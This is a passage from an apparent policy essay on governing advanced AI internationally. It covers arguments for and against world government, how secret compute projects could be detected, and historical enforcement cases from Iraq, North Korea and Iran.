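An authority limited to AI could not restrict later dangerous inventions in other fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for an authority with wider powers in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), and his argument does not depend on AI.

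Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one mainly through luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and huge factories, but he asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. People can't put a ball back, because they have no reliable way to uninvent something.

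His next premise is that the world is in what he calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they died too.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade.

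Bostrom considers four remedies. Humanity could stop developing technology, but he regards a general halt as unrealistic and very harmful. It could try to change people's motives, but a small remainder would still be dangerous. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be about 800 of them, and an education programme that reformed 99 percent would leave eight. The third remedy is policing so thorough that it stops crimes before they happen, which he illustrates with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. The fourth is global governance strong enough to solve any problem between states.

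Which remedy ASI calls for may depend on who can build it. As long as building it takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, the danger comes from states and large companies, and governance might be enough. If better algorithms ever let someone build it on a few home computers, governments would have to watch individuals.

The argument does not by itself show that a world government is needed. If every state policed its own territory well, nobody would need a global police force, and states can negotiate a treaty about a danger they already understand. General powers become attractive because nobody knows which invention will be the black ball, and there may not be time to negotiate once it has been invented. But these powers would be dangerous even if no black ball existed, as Bostrom accepts. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. He argues only that the more likely it is, the stronger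 the reason for these powers, and that this reason must be weighed against the harm they could do.

In an earlier paper, "What Is a Singleton?" (2006), he had called this result a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A democratic world government could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The term is useful here because a company or state that built ASI first might become a singleton without anyone having agreed to a world government.

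### Wendt's inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003) that a world state will form whether or not anyone plans it. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his view, people and groups struggle to make others recognise them as equals, and weapons grow steadily more destructive in a world without a common authority. Refusing to recognise others therefore becomes more and more dangerous.

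Wendt expects five stages, the first four of which each fail to satisfy this demand and give way to the next. States begin in a system where they may conquer each other. They then form a society that respects sovereignty but still permits limited wars. In a world society they settle disputes peacefully, but nobody protects them from a state that stops doing so. Collective security adds that protection, but members can withdraw it. Only a world state, the fifth stage, makes the protection binding. He guessed that the process would take another century or two.

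Wendt's critics doubt that a world state is inevitable. Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that leaders can refuse to take the next step towards one, however strong the pressure. Even if Wendt is right, his timetable is too slow to help if ASI arrives within years. He also argues that a world empire created by conquest would be unstable because its subjects would keep demanding recognition, but a ruler with ASI might be able to ignore those demands indefinitely.

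### Who advocates a world government for AI

Very few people argue for a world government to enforce restrictions on dangerous AI. Bostrom analyses the case for a world government, and Wendt predicted one without reference to advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want an international monopoly over only one technology. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book's website offers a draft treaty, want an agency with inspectors but no general power to govern.

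In "Superintelligence and the Future of Governance" (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres argued that as dangerous technologies spread to individuals, the only plausible escape might be a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence. This would not help people who want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, because it requires building one.

World federalists campaign for a democratic world government, and surveys have found some public support for the idea. Their movement grew out of the fear of nuclear war in the 1940s, when Albert Einstein was one of its best-known supporters. They added AI to their reasons only later.

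### Despotism and civil war

Immanuel Kant stated the classic objection in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought laws lose their force as a government extends over more territory, so a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free states. He thought reason called for a world republic in principle, but he did not expect states to accept one.

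India now has more people than the whole world did in Kant's time, and it is still a federation with elections, so size alone doesn't seem to produce despotism. But the technology that lets India's government run such a large country could also help a tyrant watch everyone on Earth. Kant expected a world despotism to fall apart eventually, and AI surveillance might prevent that.

Wendt replies that without a world state, people are already subject to violence by foreign governments they did not elect and cannot hold to account. A Pacific islander, for example, has no vote on whether the United States and China fight a nuclear war. This is a good argument for giving people some say over the great powers, but it doesn't show that a world government would give them that say. Victims of a bad world government would also be unable to escape abroad, as victims of a bad national government sometimes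 can.

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, warned in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the prospect of a world government would be an invitation to prepare for world civil war. If a central authority controls everything, every faction has more reason to fight over it. Civil wars can be as deadly as wars between states. By common estimates, the Taiping Rebellion in China killed at least 20 million people between 1850 and 1864, about as many as the First World War.

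Defenders can answer that rebels without nuclear weapons or ASI would do less damage than great powers that have both. This is plausible once the provinces have disarmed, but a civil war that broke out while the government was still taking their weapons could be nuclear. An authority that governed only AI would give factions less to fight over, unless it also had the only ASI.

### How great powers would disarm

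An authority can compel the United States only if it is stronger than the United States or controls something the country cannot do without. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, held that America could give up the bomb only after an enforceable law had banned war. But nobody could enforce such a law against a country that still had the bomb.

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn tried to escape this circle in *World Peace Through World Law* (1958). They wanted every country to cut its forces by a tenth each year for ten years, while the UN built up a force of several hundred thousand soldiers. Because all countries would disarm at the same rate, none would lose its relative position along the way. But a country that hid 1 percent of an arsenal of 5,000 warheads would have 50 when everyone else had none, and the UN's soldiers could do little about it.

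Wendt thinks rational great powers would eventually rather share power than live with growing threats from those they exclude. They might, but only if their leaders believed the threats were greater than the risk of disarming. The United States and the Soviet Union faced thousands of each other's warheads for decades without reaching that conclusion.

A single-field authority would at least let countries keep their armies. That makes it easier to join, but a nuclear power could then refuse an order to close a data centre. Finke warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, and he would let them withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. A treaty can allow this, but an authority could not compel the strongest states if they were free to leave whenever they disliked its rulings.

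### Deudney's union without a sovereign

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are insecure both when nobody restrains the powerful and when one ruler has all the power. He rejects the choice between leaving states unrestrained and putting a government over them, and uses the word "negarchy" for an order in which the members bind one another and nobody holds final authority.

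Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up the right to make war and treaties on their own, but kept their militias. The federal army was tiny, with about 16,000 men on the eve of the Civil War. Congress, the president and the courts could each obstruct the others. He thinks nuclear weapons call for a similar union on a world scale. They give one leader only minutes to make an enormous decision, so Deudney wants arms control that slows weapons down and gives more people the power to prevent their use.

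The obvious objection is that this union ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. It also protected slavery for most of a century, partly because the states could resist the centre so well. Deudney can reply that it kept the peace among heavily armed states for over seventy years, but those states shared a language, a recent revolution and a fear of European empires, none of which the United States and China share.

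His idea may suit an AI ban better than it suits most laws, because a ban aims to stop something from happening. In the Nevada case, the American veto protected the suspect because the chips would keep running unless the council acted. Finke describes proposals that would reverse this by giving signatories keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Enforcement would then not require a central authority stronger than the United States or China. China could stop a registered data centre in Nevada without sending inspectors or winning a vote, and the United States could do the same in China.

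Hardware that both governments would trust for this does not yet exist. Either government could also shut down the other's data centres, including those that hospitals and banks rely on, during a quarrel over Taiwan, unless the keys controlled only large training runs. The keys would not work on chips that a government had built or bought in secret.

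## Whether a forbidden project can be seen in time

A government may still have secret chips, whatever keys, vetoes or inspectors an agreement provides. How much this matters depends on breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden result after it stops complying.

Breakout can be open or secret. Suppose a country expels the inspectors from a declared data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and starts a run of 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs have probably already passed that size, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With the chips at half their top speed, the run takes about 23 days. Everyone knows about it on the first day, so the difficulty is responding. In a secret breakout, the run may finish before anyone notices it.

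A violator that must first obtain chips needs much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They accept a shorter breakout time in their draft treaty, which keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, an advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. The paper considers only whether this is technically possible, leaving aside the legal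 and commercial obstacles that have often delayed American export controls.

Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten data centres with 100,000 chips each. Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. The large data centres Epoch has located hold only 15 percent of the total.

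Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, still prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because several data centres can work on the same training run. Future chips could help by proving their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. The delay would show the chip's maximum distance from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The method works only if the key stays secret.

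In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that chips able to resist tampering by a government were probably two to five years away. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call for a world register of chips that records every transfer. They concede that some parts of their plan are not ready for use, particularly those that require hardware changes.

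### Inspecting and monitoring data centres

Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips at declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking that new data centres have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

Counting chips does not show how they are being used, which matters because the rules may allow running an existing model but forbid training a new one. One remedy is for the owner to log every job and for inspectors to rerun a sample on a computer both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

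The margin for error is small. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of them, the remaining 72,000 would be enough for about 1.3 × 10²³ operations at half speed. Over eight months, the unaccounted hours would be enough for about 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A model that answers questions sends out little more than text, whereas chips that train a model together exchange far more data. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Most of the other methods they examined needed years of research, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that need substantial development. Scher would also like AI systems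 to review developers' code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But both governments would have to trust the reviewing system and know that it had seen all the code.

More intrusive access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors could ask to see everything that runs on the chips or, as a last resort, watch the owner switch them off and check that they stay off. Switching the chips off would be reliable, but it would end all legal use of them, so governments would be less willing to agree to it.

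### Finding a hidden site

These checks don't cover undeclared data centres. Satellites are one of the best ways to find them without their governments' help. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for classifying satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size.

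Smaller sites look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power 100 H100s. A site too small for satellites to recognise could still hold 1,000 H100s, which at half speed would perform 10²⁴ operations in 23 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger one would be hard to hide. Their estimate that satellites can reliably find a site with 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing that do not depend on other governments.

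### People who know about it

A secret project also needs people, some of whom may talk. Scher listed 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying a ban, and he expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could use both now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects from their tips, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for a whistleblower's family.

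Inspectors could also interview AI researchers now. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the most advanced AI research, so inspectors could talk to many of them regularly, and people might notice if several disappeared into a secret programme. But methods that are ready to use may not work. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and no country has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

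Research can also leave little physical evidence. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. If AI systems learn to do most of the research themselves, a secret project would need chips but few or no human experts, so inspectors would have hardly anyone to interview.

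### How quickly small clusters could become dangerous

The draft treaty leaves sixteen H100s unmonitored. Each can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at 50 percent use, the sixteen would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model takes 1/81 of the computation after four years, and the same sixteen chips can do it in 18 days.

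This threefold rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a plausible range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The paper also uses a newer estimate of 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.54 to 6.75. This estimate is based on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

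*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one measure of ability, gives a much higher estimate. Among the models with the most efficient methods, it finds that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about ninefold a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 40.

The range is so wide because researchers must first work out how much extra computation alone would have improved the models. Suppose better methods add three points a year to a model's score. If ten times the computation would also add three points, a year of better methods reduces the computation needed by a factor of ten. If ten times the computation would add six points, the factor is only about three, and if it would add two, about thirty.

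The table shows how long sixteen H100s would need to match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | 20 months | 8.5 months |
| 3-fold | 5 months | 18 days |
| 9-fold | 18 days | 5 hours |
| 40-fold | 22 hours | 49 seconds |

The 49-second figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to assume that the highest rates will last four years. Small runs may also benefit less than large ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a well-known estimate puts the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain could be only twentyfold for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. At that rate, about 1.35-fold a year, the sixteen chips would still need more than 14 months after four years of progress. But they could do far larger runs than 10¹⁶ operations, so their gains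 would probably fall between the two estimates.

A ban on research would slow progress as well. Scher guesses that criminalizing advanced AI research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress fell to a tenth of its current rate, work that now takes four years would take forty. But he calls his figure speculative, and progress may not fall in proportion to effort. A government's own secret project would also be unlikely to face punishment in that government's courts.

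A model that matches one trained with 10²⁴ operations would not necessarily be dangerous, since people already use many models of that size. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. If it takes 10²⁷ operations today, the requirement would drop to 10²⁴ in a little over six years if it fell threefold each year, and in a little over three if it fell ninefold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a treaty's cap whenever a new model matches the scores of earlier ones with less computation.

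Developers may also learn to spread large training runs over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) across continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs. The paper warns that if they do, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect those runs.

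### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Peter Barnett helped write MIRI's draft treaty and assumes enforcement would follow similar lines. He describes fifteen developments that could cause this loss, in four groups: governments could lose track of chips, limits on training could stop working as methods improve, someone could build a dangerous model, or politics could stop governments from acting. The last could happen, for instance, if economies came to depend on continued progress in AI or the United States and China went to war.

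Barnett rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, none of them political. A government that refuses inspectors can later admit them, but nobody can withdraw an efficient training method once it is widely known.

A developer cannot prove that it has deleted a model. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and training leaves many copies on different chips. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, and breakout time could shrink from weeks to the time it takes to start a program.

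Barnett doubts that governments will recognise the point of no return before they pass it, so he wants them to prepare now. They would require new chips to report their location, keep the chip industry concentrated, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The United States and China would tell each other where their main data centres are and what their AI systems can do. He thinks these steps would cost relatively little and would let governments decide on a ban later.

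Barnett's ratings are judgements, and the estimates of algorithmic progress he cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so governments cannot tell whether waiting five years would be fatal or harmless. That favours steps they can later undo, such as exchanging information, over expensive permanent ones. He also points out that governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips. Preparing openly for a ban could therefore make it harder to enforce, unless tracking starts first.

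### What each enforcer could see

As long as a dangerous project needs tens of thousands of chips, states can watch each other fairly well from outside. A dominant state has satellites, spies and influence over chip suppliers, though it has no right to enter a Chinese data centre. States that rely on mutual sabotage can see about as much. A treaty adds registers, interviews and inspectors at declared sites. A world authority could use the same methods without asking each government for permission.

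If a few hundred chips became enough for a forbidden project, no enforcer could rely on watching from outside a country. Mutual sabotage would be weakened most, because each side would face thousands of possible targets in a country where it has no police. A dominant state would have to persuade or force other governments to search their own territory. All four arrangements would require surveillance inside every country, which a government could turn against its citizens.

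If each of the UN's 193 members had a 99 percent chance of keeping its territory free of forbidden projects, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 14 percent. A world authority would face the same difficulty, because it would have to police the same 193 countries. If one team could inspect 50 sites a year, 400 teams could cover 20,000 known data centres, which an international agency might manage. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as 100 H100s, and visiting a million of them each year would take 20,000 teams. The authority would end up relying on local police, who know the area, speak the language and can work with the courts.

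National police would often be enough to find a forbidden project. They are better placed than foreign inspectors when a company is hiding the project from a government that wants to enforce the ban. If that government lacks money or skills, others can help. The main difficulty arises when a government runs or protects the project itself, because its police will not report it.

The draft treaty tries to address this by having national authorities search for small clusters while international inspectors oversee the searches. Scher also proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. These are meant to guard against lax policing at home and overreach by foreigners. A world authority could also search when the host refused, if it could get past the guards. The spread of small projects is therefore a good argument for outside checks on national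 police, but a weaker one for replacing those police with a world force.

If ordinary home computers ever became powerful enough, even a world authority might be unable to enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could monitor all those machines and think it would be wrong to do so.

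## Whether violators get punished

Spotting a secret data centre does not make a government give it up. A government that is thinking of cheating has reason to hold back only if

*d* × *s* × *P* > *G*.

Here *d* is the chance that others detect the violation, *s* is the chance that they punish a detected violation, *P* is the penalty, and *G* is what the violator gains. Suppose detection is 90 percent likely, but other governments punish only one in five of the violations they detect. The chance of punishment is then 0.18, so the penalty must exceed 5.6 times the gain to deter the violation. Perfect detection would lower this only to 5 times. Punishing two in five detected violations would lower it to 2.8 times, with detection still at 90 percent.

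This assumes that the violator keeps the gain after punishment. If the punishment also ends the project, as under mutual sabotage, a penalty of 4.6 times the gain is enough. The penalty needed falls to about a quarter of the gain if governments stop nine in ten of the projects they detect.

Punishment must come before a country finishes building artificial superintelligence (ASI), because afterwards the country may be strong enough to ignore sanctions or defeat an attack. If a project takes ten months and spies discover it after four, other countries have six months to act, so eight months of diplomacy would take too long.

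The chances in the formula are the violator's own estimates. Leaders base these estimates partly on what happened to earlier violators, so the history of other treaties matters even if AI is unlike anything those treaties covered.

### Treaties with and without enforcement

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The paper found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of 82, using 199 estimates for 53 treaties. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment and other subjects had no measurable effect overall.

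The review also compared treaty provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They also report that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. One possible reason is that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. A government could join an AI ban for the same reason.

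These results count against an AI treaty that has inspectors but no penalties, though not decisively. The review covered only treaties among three or more countries, so it left out the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow. Governments may also accept enforcement clauses mainly where they already intend to comply. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to achieve less, which supports starting with the United States and China.

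In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued, more hopefully, that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most violations to vague rules, a lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes that nobody controls. Their remedies were clearer rules, technical and financial help, and openness. They thought openness could deter even deliberate cheats, because a government that expects to be discovered also expects to gain less from cheating. This argument would apply to an AI project whose main value lay in a secret lead, since rivals who discovered it could start their own.

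In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that compliance is high because states choose easy treaties. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by three quarters and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to simpler pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

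In one model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, a threat to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to keep both from cheating. A deeper cut makes cheating more tempting, so the threatened suspension has to last longer. Even a threat to end the agreement permanently can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but in general the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as a treaty requires more.

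Many Cold War arms agreements were shallow by this standard. The interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side had or was building. The next agreement, SALT II, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. The later START treaty was deeper, cutting warheads by about 40 percent, and had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues were unsure how much weight to give this case, because the Soviet system was collapsing and the country might have cut its arsenal anyway.

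Members cheated more on the Washington Naval Treaty, which required more of them. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the tonnage limit by about 3,000 tons each, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent heavier than Japan had announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about.

If a cap on AI training were set just above the largest planned run, compliance would probably be excellent. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations, which several developers had already exceeded by 2025, would restrict developers much more, so on this argument it needs correspondingly strong enforcement. Chayes and Chayes may still be right about many smaller violations, such as a university forgetting to register twenty chips, where a reminder and perhaps some help with the paperwork would be enough.

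Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can change how states behave even if it mostly attracts states that would have behaved well anyway. Good compliance therefore doesn't prove that a treaty was useless, just as it doesn't prove that punishment was unnecessary.

Trade law is the best example of rules and enforcement growing stronger together. Under the postwar trade agreement known as GATT, a government accused of breaking the rules could block the ruling against it, as the United States could in the Nevada case. Since 1995, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper trade commitments of that time without this change. But even automatic enforcement depended on the consent of the strongest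 member. In December 2019 the United States disabled the WTO's appeals court by blocking the appointment of judges, so a government that lost a case could stall the ruling by appealing to a court that could not meet.

Trade rules are also easier to enforce than an AI ban because the injured country can respond in kind. If France raises a tariff on Brazilian beef, Brazil can raise one on French wine. Responding in kind to a forbidden ASI project would mean starting another one. A government that fears losing control of ASI would not want to do that, so an AI treaty must rely on other penalties.

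### Sanctions as a deterrent

The threat of economic sanctions may deter governments from pursuing nuclear programmes, so counting only the times when sanctions were imposed can understate their effect. Nicholas Miller examined 22 American attempts to stop a programme that was already under way and found that three succeeded. In Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a discussion of Miller's book, Matthew Fuhrmann compares looking only at such cases to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets issued, without counting the drivers who slowed down.

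*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) studies a sample of countries from around the world between 1950 and 2000. In the 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by passing laws that required them against states seeking nuclear weapons. From then on, states that relied on the United States for trade, aid or protection tended not to start a programme. The states that still started one were isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions against them usually failed. Nearly a dozen countries began bomb programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed (Brown University, *Nicholas Miller*).

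In the same years, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect (1970) and exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales (mid-1970s). Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, thinks the effects are hard to separate, but Miller found the same pattern after accounting for treaty membership. Andrew Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to stop the spread of the bomb. Coe thinks the two superpowers colluded against everyone else because each expected that if it armed its friends, the other would do the same.

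If Miller is right, sanctions could deter a small country that relies on the United States for chips and protection. They would do much less to deter China, and no group of countries has comparable power over the United States. Coe's account suggests that sanctions would work better against third countries if Washington and Beijing jointly threatened to impose them.

The threat also weakens when the enforcer wants something else from the violator. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help there and played down its concerns about Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

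Miller later argued in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that a government must also believe it will escape punishment if it complies. If it expects sanctions almost as severe for obeying a rule as for violating it, it has little reason to obey. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. Eight years later, the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. NATO was responding to his violence against an uprising, but other governments could see that disarming had not protected him.

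Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) expect American non-proliferation policy to lose more of its influence because of a less favourable balance of power, political polarization at home and a decline in American legitimacy abroad. An AI restriction that relied on American sanctions would have the same weaknesses.

### Iraq under three enforcers

In June 1981 Israel, acting alone, destroyed a reactor in an air raid on Iraq. Iraq had bought the reactor from France, and Israel suspected that Saddam Hussein would use it to make material for bombs. The UN Security Council condemned the raid but did not punish Israel. Iraq then began a larger, secret programme based on enriching uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid had made Saddam more committed to getting a bomb. The raid delayed one route to nuclear weapons but encouraged Iraq to take another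 that outsiders could not see, so it is a poor precedent for mutual sabotage.

The second enforcer was the Security Council. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with sanctions to stay until it did. UN inspectors could go anywhere and destroy what they found. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site. The inspectors uncovered a programme that the IAEA's routine visits had missed, and they dismantled it over the following years.

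No other international body has come as close to acting as a world authority over a state's weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and at first none of the permanent members of the Council protected it. By 1998 Russia, China and France wanted to ease the pressure on Iraq. The inspectors left that December, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and a few allies invaded anyway, without a new UN Security Council decision. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

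UN enforcement had worked in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, but the United States, the most powerful state, did not believe it. Saddam Hussein was partly to blame, since he had obstructed inspectors for years and wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous. An AI violator who reformed would find it even harder to prove, because no one can show that every copy of a model is gone.

### North Korea

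The IAEA caught North Korea early, in 1992, when its inspectors found that plutonium samples did not match what the government had declared. They asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the country to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. In 1994 American officials considered bombing the reactor, but they feared a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul.

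Instead, they made a bargain in which North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and receive fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze held for eight years and ended after the United States discovered that North Korea had secretly begun to enrich uranium. By then, according to Miller, the United States had repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised.

North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after the inspectors noticed the discrepancy. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after this test. It tightened them after later tests, but the programme continued. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

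The chance of detecting North Korea's violations turned out to be close to 1, but detection made little difference because every government that could have stopped North Korea had a reason not to. A country that broke an AI ban could protect itself in the same way if it could do enough damage to a neighbour. The eight-year freeze, the best result anyone has achieved with North Korea, came from a bargain. Coe criticises Miller for treating inducements as less effective than sanctions. He thinks offers, like threats, work when they are large enough and the other side believes them.

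### Iran

Iran has faced both treaty enforcement and military force by individual states within a decade. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, it limited uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent needed for a bomb, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement also kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to shield Iran. If one of the parties complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could bring them back by vetoing that vote.

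The Iran nuclear deal placed no comparable constraint on the United States. Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations to declare nuclear material. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked Iran that day. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

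Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions formally returned in late September. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions under this procedure, but they called the step invalid and refused to recognise them. The procedure had no means of forcing the two countries to stop trading.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on the nuclear programme never began, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November.

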